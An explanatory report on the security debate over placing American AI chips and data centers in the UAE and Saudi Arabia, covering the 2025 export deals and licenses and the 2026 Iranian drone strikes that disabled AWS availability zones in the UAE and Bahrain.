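# The security debate over placing American frontier AI computing in the Gulf after the 2026 strikes on Amazon

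## What the May 2025 agreements put in the Gulf

In May 2025, while President Donald Trump toured the Middle East, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia import very large numbers of American-designed AI chips. The largest project was a data center campus in Abu Dhabi, bigger than any outside the United States. Critics argued that the region was too exposed for such important computing. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, making that exposure a practical concern for every company building there.

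The debate is about Gulf siting, which means placing American-designed AI computing on this scale in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state. One concern is physical exposure, the risk that an attack damages a data center or cuts off the power, cooling and cables it needs. The other is that China might gain from diversion, in which controlled chips reach an unauthorized buyer, or from remote access, in which people in another country use the chips over a network.

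The stakes of the security debate depend on how much computing the agreements put in the Gulf, which was less than the headlines of 2025 suggested. Governments and companies announced gigawatts of computing capacity, but by the end of February 2026, the American licenses for the two countries' national AI companies covered a few percent of what those companies planned.

### Frontier compute and why it comes in megawatts

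Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models or run them at scale. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), a cutting-edge model needs training data, algorithms, advanced chips and power-hungry data centers to hold them. Of these, the United States has a near-monopoly only on chip design, so its export policy has concentrated on chips.

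Training and running a model make different demands on a data center. A trained model consists of numbers called weights. In training, a cluster of chips passes enormous amounts of data through the model for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little each time. The chips must exchange results constantly, so they sit close together on a very fast network. In inference, which means running the finished model for users, a small group of chips can answer each request, so an operator can spread the load over many sites. Distance to the user matters more than in training, because a person is waiting for the reply. Both types of site hold the weights, so someone could steal the model by copying them from either.

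Builders describe these sites in megawatts because electricity usually limits how much they can install. The chips run day and night, and nearly all the power they draw turns into heat, which takes more power to remove. Grid connections and cooling systems also last far longer than chips, which operators replace every few years, so megawatts are a better measure of a site's lasting size than a chip count. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Finding that much power in the United States is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations says the commercial logic of the deals rests on complex permitting and limited grid capacity in the United States and abundant capital and energy in the Gulf.

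### The licensing rules before May 2025

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. Exporters of AI chips apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to three lists of countries, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few close partners that also appear on more favorable lists. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar among the countries covered.

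Under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of approval to most of the newly covered countries, but not to any buyer headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent company in, Macau or a D:5 country, the group that includes China. On paper, an Emirati company could therefore expect approval, but the Dubai branch of a Chinese company could not.

Controls were tighter in practice than on paper. Microsoft (2025) says it was one of the few companies licensed to ship GPUs to the UAE under the Biden administration, and credits its work to meet the cybersecurity and national security conditions. Those licenses let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country, counting newer chips as multiples of that older model. Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. According to the Council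 on Foreign Relations, the US government required G42 to get rid of its Chinese hardware as a condition of that investment. Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement in 2024 on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case system with a worldwide one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on January 15, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on model weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt from the restrictions,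 while China, Russia and Iran faced the harshest ones. About 150 countries in the middle tier faced caps on the chips they could import. Saudi Arabia and the UAE resented being placed in this tier.

The caps never took effect. On May 13, two days before the May 15 compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The Saudi company Humain announced its Nvidia partnership the same day. Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus on May 15.

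The rescission removed the caps but left the 2023 license requirement in place. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the rescission with making the imports possible, which is right only about the caps. BIS still had to approve every large shipment to G42 or Humain, and that requirement accounts for much of the gap between what the two companies announced in 2025 and what they received.

### The UAE agreement

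The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for a UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. According to the release, American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, could use the site to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles.

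A week later the partners named the first gigawatt Stargate UAE, after OpenAI's data center program. According to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a release on the Emirati president's official website, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Blackwell-generation GB300 systems, Cisco provides networking and security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. At least part of this was less firm than a contract. In Cisco's announcement, reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, the partners sign a memorandum of understanding and the gigawatt is a "target capacity".

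Most of the public language suggests that the computing is meant for inference. The Commerce Department refers to "latency-friendly services", the Emirati release mentions low-latency inferencing, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes reaching users within the same 2,000-mile radius. But the published terms don't rule out training, and OpenAI describes the wider Stargate program as "frontier-scale compute capacity". The difference matters if a site is damaged, because an operator can move users' requests to another site far more easily than it can move a training run.

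In return the UAE promised money and safeguards. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), it pledged to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This promise supports a broader commitment, made in March 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. OpenAI's announcement also pairs the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. Later press accounts instead describe each side matching the other dollar for dollar (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, drawing on Bloomberg). Matching capacity could require a quite different investment from matching dollars, and the word "finance" leaves room for the UAE to count a stake in projects that American companies would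 have built anyway.

The safeguards are mostly about China, although neither government named it when describing them. The UAE agreed to align its national security regulations further with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The two governments would also strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which require an operator to establish who is really renting its chips. The Commerce Department reserved the computing for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers". G42 itself could gain access as one of these providers if Washington approved it.

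These terms do not address an attack from outside. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned air defense for the campus or who would bear the loss if an attack destroyed it. The negotiators focused on keeping the chips out of the wrong hands, and the prewar debate over placing them in the Gulf was largely about the same issue.

The US and UAE governments did not publish the number of chips. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted at the time that the official statements also did not specify which chips the campus would use, and cited a figure from Reuters and others of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs a year, starting in 2025. Nearly every account of the deal has since repeated that figure, which came from reporting on a preliminary agreement.

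### What Humain announced

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025 as a single company for data centers, cloud services and Arabic-language models. Nvidia (2025) announced up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, with "several hundred thousand" GPUs, beginning with a cluster of 18,000 GB300s. Humain itself aimed for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Decoder. It also had a separate $10 billion arrangement with Nvidia's rival AMD.

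The figure usually cited for Humain, 600,000 Nvidia chips, dates from six months after the May agreements. HUMAIN (2025) announced on November 19 that it planned to deploy "up to" that many over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The company did not say how many would go to each country, so the 600,000 is not a figure for the Gulf alone.

Two parts of the November plan are for sites in Saudi Arabia. Elon Musk's AI company xAI would join Humain in a data center of more than 500 megawatts, starting with the 18,000-chip cluster from May. Humain said this site would help train future versions of xAI's Grok models, a clearer case of frontier training in the Gulf than anything in the Stargate UAE announcements. Amazon's cloud division would run up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh for both training and inference. Humain's release calls all of these chips Nvidia GPUs, while Amazon's *AWS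 and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) calls them "AI accelerators" and includes Amazon's own Trainium chips in the total.

### From megawatts to chips

The UAE announced its plans mainly in megawatts and gigawatts of power, and Humain mainly in numbers of chips, so comparing them requires a conversion. As a rule of thumb, 100 megawatts can power about 35,000 GB300-class chips. That is nearly 3 kilowatts per chip, well above what the chip itself draws, because the total also covers the other processors, the network and the cooling. At that rate, one gigawatt can power about 350,000 chips, and five gigawatts about 1.75 million.

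| Plan or license | Stated size | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 megawatts | 70,000 chips |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 gigawatt | 350,000 chips |
| UAE–US AI Campus, complete | 5 gigawatts | 1.75 million chips |
| Reported UAE imports | 500,000 chips a year | 1.4 gigawatts a year |
| Humain's first cluster | 18,000 chips | 50 megawatts |
| Humain's three-year plan, including US sites | 600,000 chips | 1.7 gigawatts |
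| G42's license of November 2025 | 35,000 chips | 100 megawatts |
| Humain's license of November 2025 | 35,000 chips | 100 megawatts |

The rule is approximate and depends on the chip. *Sheikh Mohamed, Trump launch largest AI campus outside US*, in Economy Middle East, reported an estimate that Lennart Heim, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made when the campus was announced. He estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip, which is 2 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts rather than 100. By the rule of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the 500 megawatts that Humain and Nvidia announced in May would support 175,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with "several hundred thousand".

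Each new generation of chips has tended to draw more power per chip and do much more computing with it, so a campus that fills up late would hold fewer chips than the table lists but have more computing power. The reported UAE allowance runs through at least two generations after Blackwell, which Nvidia calls Rubin and Feynman. A cap on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power over time unless it is defined in terms of a reference chip, as it was in the November 2025 licenses.

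### What had arrived by February 2026

The deals made very little progress in the months after Trump's visit. That autumn, AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* (2025), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, described them as stalled and only possibly getting back on track. It mentioned bipartisan concern over Chinese influence in the Gulf as one source of resistance in Washington.

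American companies got their licenses first. In September 2025, Microsoft received approval to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s to the UAE. The number of physical chips was much smaller, since one GB300 has the computing power of several A100s. In early October, BIS reportedly licensed Nvidia to supply other American operators in the country. Tom's Hardware reported that these permits did not cover G42, the company building the campus.

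The US Commerce Department did not approve chip sales to G42 and Humain until November 19. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (reported in Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The approvals carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. BIS was still discussing them with the two companies. G42 said it would run the chips inside its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, approved under BIS guidelines.

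The licenses covered only a small share of the planned chips. G42's 35,000 chips would fill half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, or 2 percent of the full campus. Humain received a license for about 35,000 chips on the same day it announced its plan for 600,000, though chips for its American sites would not need an export license.

Delivery also lagged behind permission, though Humain moved faster than G42. Young's *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* reports that a shipment arrived before the end of 2025. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wanted the chips running by the new year but gave no quantity. Ben's Bites' *G42 CEO Peng Xiao says AI chip shipments from Nvidia, AMD* relays a Bloomberg report in which Xiao expected G42's first shipments "within the next few months", while the 200-megawatt site was still under construction.

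The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced "the first batch of advanced chips" only on May 8, 2026, two months after the strikes on Amazon. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) presents these as the first such chips in the country, but they can't have been, since Microsoft had been running Nvidia's A100s, H100s and H200s there for some time. The announcement more likely referred to the first batch for the Emirati side under the May 2025 agreement. If so, Stargate UAE was still under construction and had not received its chips when the drones struck in March, and the advanced American AI chips already in use in the UAE were mostly in data centers that American companies ran for their own customers.

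## The case for and against Gulf siting before the war

The best-known critics of Gulf siting could accept the American-run data centers that held most of the UAE's advanced AI chips in February 2026. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* in Foreign Policy on May 8, 2025, a week before Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. They warned against exporting hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but saw less risk in limited sales, especially to data centers that American companies operate.

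The article called for Washington to drive a hard bargain. American companies could build some data centers with local partners such as G42 but would keep their largest and most advanced operations out of the region. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors and give American officials the access to verify how customers used the technology. These terms reflected a fear of repeating the dependence on Middle Eastern oil that had distorted American foreign policy for half a century, but the article never mentions drones or missiles.

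Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis, a Carnegie colleague, took up that danger in the Washington Post on about July 22, 2025, in an article headlined "The gulf is not the place to build the world's AI infrastructure". The subtitle gave drones as the reason. When he shared the article, Winter-Levy (2025) wrote that Trump's plan would put a key part of the world's AI infrastructure in places highly vulnerable to drone attack, and that physical security "has barely registered in the public debate".

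### The critics' four claims

Critics warned of four risks: physical attack, Chinese access to the chips, theft of model weights, and the leverage a host state would gain over Washington. Any one of these warnings could be right without the others, and reducing one risk could increase another. American ownership of a data center, for example, makes the chips less likely to end up in China but makes the building a more attractive target for Iran.

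Physical exposure is a serious objection only if several conditions are met. An enemy must have weapons that can reach the site, choose to use them on a data center rather than an oil terminal or an air base, and get some of them past the air defenses. The attack must cause losses that the operator can't avoid by moving work elsewhere. Finally, the risk must be greater than at realistic alternative sites, which have their own risks, such as power failures in Texas.

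Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin made the fullest prewar version of this argument in *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published shortly before the war. They wrote that Iran and its proxies had already attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in the Gulf states and could now target data centers, their power supply and the undersea cables that connect them. In 2019 drones hit two Saudi Aramco processing plants and disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. In 2024 four cables in the Red Sea were cut, which disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthis denied responsibility.

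Past attacks on Gulf oil facilities are good evidence that attackers can reach valuable sites in the region and are willing to hit economic targets, but weaker evidence about the consequences of a hit. Marks points out in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Aramco had spare capacity and reserves to draw on while it recovered. Computing can't be stockpiled like oil, though an operator can keep spare chips in Europe. A war would show fairly quickly whether Iran aimed at data centers and whether its weapons got through. Learning the effects of losing a frontier cluster would require damage to one, or at least a well-documented outage at a site with similar power and cooling.

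The claim about China covers both diversion of chips and remote access to them. An inspector who can get into the building can detect diversion by counting the missing chips. Remote access leaves every chip in place, so detecting it requires knowing who the customers are, including those who rent through an intermediary. LCRS Politica's *Can the Gulf really become an AI superpower?*, a reposted press article, quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the RAND Corporation warning that Chinese companies could get around American restrictions by training their models in the Gulf.

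Both versions assume that the Gulf companies' ties to China survive a formal break. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 cut its ties with Huawei in 2023, because China usually objects to such decisions. That is weak evidence, since Beijing may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a major trading partner. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* gives a more concrete example. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, but control of them passed to another investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also oversees G42.

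Even the critics did not want to shut out every Chinese customer. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a checklist published on May 16, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed restricting remote use of the chips for training advanced models and for military or intelligence work. They saw some benefit in keeping other Chinese users dependent on foreign cloud services. By their standard, a Chinese company's name on a customer list would prove little without evidence of how the company was using the chips.

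Critics developed the argument about theft of model weights in less detail. It depends on companies keeping valuable weights at Gulf sites, and on those sites being easier to breach, through the network or the staff, than sites in the United States. *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues more generally that once American hardware and software are abroad, "adversaries can more easily target and acquire them". The Carnegie checklist called for large data centers to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI and to match the security required of federal contractors that handle unclassified data. That is arguably a low standard for files that foreign intelligence services would want.

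A confirmed theft of model weights from a Gulf site would support the critics' claim, but the absence of one would be weak evidence against it, because copying leaves the original weights in place and the victim may never notice. Independent security audits and the companies' choices about which models to run in the Gulf would be more informative. China also tries to steal technology inside the United States, so the critics needed to show that the Gulf adds to the risk.

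The last claim is that Gulf governments could gain "some significant degree of leverage" over both American technology companies and American foreign policy if a large share of American computing ended up in the region, as Winter-Levy told CNN (2025). *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, which he and Phillips-Robins published in Just Security in June, describes how a host state that was unhappy with Washington could freeze its payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Washington could respond by refusing to license replacements, which the host would need because AI chips last only three to five years. The host's leverage is therefore greatest just after a large delivery and declines as the chips age.

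The risk also depends on the number of chips, which the Carnegie checklist counted in H100s, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. The checklist treated exports of tens of thousands over two to three years as a manageable risk. By its estimates, more than about 400,000 in two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course for frontier-scale data centers, and more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world. At the checklist's conversion rate for the GB200, a close relative of the GB300, G42's license of November 2025 was worth roughly 90,000 H100s. That is little more than a quarter of the 320,000 that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a foreign company with strong security buy by 2027. When the war began, most of the leverage that critics feared did not yet exist.

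A concession that Washington made because of the computing would be evidence for the leverage claim. Such a concession would be hard to identify, because the United States already had other reasons to please these governments, including oil, investment and military bases.

### What supporters expected to gain

The Trump administration thought Biden's controls had hurt American companies more than protected them. Its officials believed the controls capped companies' revenue and market share, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Nvidia had earned $17 billion in China over the previous year, against more than $61 billion in the United States, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the lost sales could have paid for American jobs and innovation. Selling to the Gulf would bring in new revenue and let American companies compete directly with Chinese ones there.

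The Gulf also offered energy and capital, while the strain on American grids looked likely to get worse. AGSI cites a BloombergNEF estimate that AI data centers' share of US electricity use would more than double by 2035, from about 3.5 percent in 2024. Gulf governments could approve sites quickly. The Middle East Institute estimated in December 2025 that the six Gulf monarchies could together account for 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips. Lawfare suggested that Gulf money could also pay for American cloud services in poorer countries, on the model of Microsoft and G42's investment in Kenya.

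Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy disputed the need for Gulf power. They argued that much of the American power shortage came from permitting rules that the government could change, and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had spare energy and were more reliable allies. They also argued that every AI company was trying to buy all the chips it could find, so selling chips to the Gulf would leave fewer for American companies. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) disagreed. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, they argued that the deals would strengthen the supply of computing available to the United States.

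Which side was right depends on whether chips or powered data centers are scarcer. A powered site in Abu Dhabi adds to total computing capacity if finished chips are sitting unused for lack of electricity, but if powered buildings elsewhere are waiting for chips, it takes chips from them. According to press reports, G42 was to receive a fifth of the UAE's yearly chip imports and American companies the rest, so most of the chips would have remained American-owned after leaving the United States. American ownership weakens the critics' argument about scarcity but does not reduce the physical risk, since a drone would do as much damage to an Oracle server as to one owned by G42.

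Supporters' strategic argument was that China would gain influence in the Gulf if the United States held back. Soliman (2025) warned that if Washington turned away partners that had shown a clear preference for American technology, China would quickly fill the vacuum. An American Security Project paper argued that export controls had already given China influence over AI in the Middle East and that Chinese systems in the Gulf could be used for surveillance. *Silicon Statecraft*, an October 2025 article in War on the Rocks, argued that whoever built first in the region would set its technical standards and dependencies.

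The critics had a strong reply about large clusters, which was that an American refusal would not have led to a Chinese version of the Abu Dhabi campus any time soon. According to Just Security, Huawei's manufacturer was on course to make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025. The UAE alone hoped to import more than that from Nvidia each year, and Nvidia's chips were more advanced. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000.

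The vacuum argument is stronger for cloud services and software, which China was already selling in the region. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare. But critics could also cite these contracts, because they put Chinese companies close to the governments that were asking for American chips.

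When supporters addressed security, they mostly talked about who might obtain the technology. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, said in Riyadh that there was "not a risk" of it falling into the wrong hands through a friend like Saudi Arabia. According to *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, OpenAI's Sam Altman called such fears naive. Patel and colleagues accepted that the concerns were real but thought the United States could address all of them. As late as January 2026, the New Lines Institute proposed a multitier security framework to prevent diversion.

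Supporters had no developed answer to the risk of air attack, and few people had asked them for one. John Bekisz, a security consultant quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, said that missile protection "has not been the top priority" for data centers, which had focused on threats such as car bombs and smuggled explosives.

### The insurance argument

Some supporters of Gulf AI investment thought the data centers would themselves make the region safer. Steven Cook, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described this reasoning in *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection*, published in Foreign Policy on February 23, 2026, five days before the war. In this view, he wrote, AI was "the mother of all insurance policies", because if Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar became critical partners of companies such as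 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the United States would be certain to guarantee their security, and they would not need a formal promise.

Cook cited the precedent of Al Udeid, an air base that Qatar built in the mid-1990s to attract American forces. The emir had recently overthrown his father and then put down a countercoup, and a few years earlier Saudi troops had overrun a Qatari border post. By 2003 the United States had moved most of its forces in Saudi Arabia to Qatar. With thousands of American troops in the country, Cook reasoned, neither angry relatives nor regional powers were likely to threaten the emir or his territory. Data centers would give Washington a similar stake in the survival of the Gulf's rulers.

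The argument combines deterrence, in which an enemy holds back because it sees the American stake, with defense, in which the United States helps after an attack. Al Udeid's recent history casts doubt on the deterrence part. Iran fired missiles at the base in June 2025, and on September 9 Israel struck Doha. Schiavi's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security* notes that this was Israel's first direct attack on a member of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Although a defender of Cook could reply that neither attack endangered the emir's rule, both came while Qatar hosted a major American base, and the deaths of soldiers would surely commit a president more firmly than damage to servers would.

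Two days after Cook's article, Semafor called the idea of AI as protection untested. Qatar had obtained a non-binding American security guarantee and Saudi Arabia a defense agreement, but arguably through ordinary diplomatic lobbying rather than promises of investment. Cook wrote that the Gulf states' adversaries would become Washington's, but the same tie could also make Washington's adversaries more hostile to the Gulf states. A data center valuable enough to earn American protection is also a worthwhile target.

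Cook's argument and the critics' claim about leverage both depend on the premise that enough American computing in the Gulf would force Washington to care more about the region. Yacoubian and Zabin accepted this premise too, concluding that computing would bind the United States to the Gulf "much more tightly than current doctrine acknowledges". Gulf rulers could see this tie as protection, while critics in Washington saw it as another dependence like the one on oil.

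### How much the critics wrote about an attack

In the first weeks after the deals, critics wrote very little about the risk of an attack. The Carnegie checklist covered chip numbers, beneficiaries, security measures and concessions, but not whether anyone could defend the sites. The Just Security article mentioned regional instability only as something that might shrink the Gulf states' budgets. The Center on Global Energy Policy discussed Iran as a party to nuclear negotiations that the chip sales might complicate, but not as a country that might attack the data centers.

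Other critics had different priorities. In the RUSI commentary, Tobias Feakin was most concerned about surveillance, military uses of AI and the strain on American alliances, but also worried about Chinese access. In the Washington Post op-ed *The folly of Trump's Gulf states AI chip deals*, Secreto asked who would control the future of AI. Democrats in Congress urged the administration to give priority to building at home. In The Cipher Brief's account of the dispute that spring, the main security worry was that China would get "backdoor" access.

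The Washington Post article of July 2025 made drones its central objection, and the CSIS article discussed attacks on infrastructure before it turned to diversion. Scroll.in later wrote that the risk had been "foreseen – and ignored". Some analysts did foresee it, but most of the plan's critics ignored it too. One likely reason is that the debate was about export licenses. A license can require a company to turn away Chinese customers or report where its chips are, but it cannot protect a data center from drones, so licensing specialists had little reason to write about air defense.

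### Predictions that a war could test

On February 28, 2026, Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by firing missiles at the Gulf states. The war that followed could provide little evidence about stolen model weights or hidden Chinese customers, but several of the other arguments implied predictions about what would happen.

Winter-Levy, Chivvis and the CSIS authors had warned that data centers in the Gulf were vulnerable and that Iran or its allies might attack them. They described a possibility, so a war in which Iran ignored data centers would have weakened their case but not disproved it. Yacoubian and Zabin also named power plants and undersea cables as possible targets, which an attacker could hit without damaging the data centers themselves.

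Cook was much firmer, writing that no geopolitical competitor "is going to mess with these countries" while the United States had a vested interest in preserving their leaders. An Iranian attack on the Gulf states would directly contradict that claim. His defenders could still fairly reply that the policy he described was barely in force. So few chips had been licensed that neither G42 nor Humain was yet indispensable to Washington. The part of his argument about defense would need a separate test, such as whether the United States sent interceptors to protect data centers or treated an attack on one as an attack on itself.

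The economic case for the Gulf could also be tested, although supporters had not framed it as a prediction about war. They had promised cheap power and fast construction. If that advantage was durable, contractors, lenders and chip suppliers would keep working during attacks, at a price that still compared well with building in the United States.

Finally, a war would put pressure on the Gulf states' choice between American and Chinese partners. Soliman and other supporters believed that these governments preferred American technology and would stay with it if Washington let them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the Gulf states might return to Chinese suppliers if they decided the United States was not keeping its commitments, and that regional instability might reduce their promised investment in America.

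## The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit a data center in the UAE owned by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The next morning, drones hit another AWS data center in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged an AWS building in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

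The strikes were a small part of Iran's response to the American and Israeli assault, which had killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and several senior officials. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, Iran attacked American bases as well as airports, hotels and oil and gas facilities in neighboring countries. Cook's claim that no competitor would "mess with" the Gulf states proved wrong within a week of its publication.

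The damaged data centers predate the May 2025 agreements. AWS opened its Bahrain sites in 2019 and its UAE sites in 2022 (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). They hosted general cloud services, not a frontier AI cluster.

### The strikes of March 1 and 2

Press accounts disagree about the dates. Tom's Hardware puts all three strikes on March 1, as does *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the second UAE strike and the Bahrain strike to March 2. Time zones probably explain the difference. AWS uses Pacific time in its public log of service problems, and the UAE is 12 hours ahead of that in winter. The later strikes came on the morning of March 2 in the Gulf, which was still the evening of March 1 in Seattle.

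AWS wrote that the first data center was hit at around 4:30 p.m. UAE time, though a later notice put the power loss at about 4:00. AWS posted its first notice at 4:51 p.m. and soon blamed a "localized power issue". About five hours after the strike, it added that "objects" had hit the building, "creating sparks and fire". At 9:56 a.m. UAE time the next day, AWS began investigating failures in Bahrain. Three minutes later, it reported new problems in the UAE.

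AWS did not mention drones until early on March 3, nearly 36 hours after its first notice, as The Stack pointed out. On March 1 it had advised customers who had lost their servers to use the undamaged UAE data centers, some of which failed the next morning.

### From fire to blackout

The drones caused structural damage and fire. AWS wrote that the fire department cut the power to the first building and its generators while fighting the fire. Backup generators protect a data center when the grid fails, but they can't help when emergency services need all electricity off. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

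Water caused further damage. The Record attributes the water to fire suppression systems inside the buildings, while *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* attributes it to firefighters. AWS mentioned only "fire suppression activities", which could mean either. AWS had to repair the buildings, power supply and cooling before it could safely restart the equipment, and engineers then had to check whether the stored data was intact.

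In Bahrain, an AWS site lost power, much as the UAE sites had, after what the company described as "a drone strike in close proximity to one of our facilities". An attacker can therefore stop a data center by striking near it, without hitting the servers.

The data centers had little protection against the strikes. *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), describes their security as guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which keep out intruders but not missiles. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that such massive buildings are also hard to hide.

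### Why losing two zones stopped the region

AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions worldwide and divides each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network, built so that the other zones can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones, and a third strike disabled one zone in Bahrain.

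Zones in a region are far enough apart to escape the same fire or power failure, but Chan reports that they are all within 100 kilometers of each other. Short distances let a service quickly write the same data to several zones before telling the customer that it is stored safely. Over thousands of kilometers, every write would take noticeably longer. But an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach all of them.

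The design mostly worked on March 1. AWS moved traffic away from the damaged zone, and its main storage service, S3, kept working normally. According to AWS, the strike did not affect customers who had spread their applications across zones. Others had more trouble. Many customers redirect their users after a failure by attaching an internet address to a different server, and for hours AWS struggled to process those requests. Demand for replacement servers also slowed the remaining zones. AWS confirmed that it had fixed the address problem at about 6 a.m. UAE time on March 2, but the second zone failed four hours later.

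AWS designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone, but not two. Systems that keep data in three places commonly accept a change only after two of them have recorded it, so that an isolated site can't accept changes that conflict with those made elsewhere. Such a system can still accept changes after losing one site, but not after losing two, even if the third site's equipment is undamaged. DynamoDB, the AWS database service, works this way. S3 also spreads data across zones, and with two down, customers had high failure rates when saving and retrieving files.

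The failure then spread to services that depend on S3 and DynamoDB, including Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and RDS, which manages their databases. Servers already running in the surviving zone generally kept working, but for a time nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. The web console and command-line tools that customers would use to move their data out were also failing.

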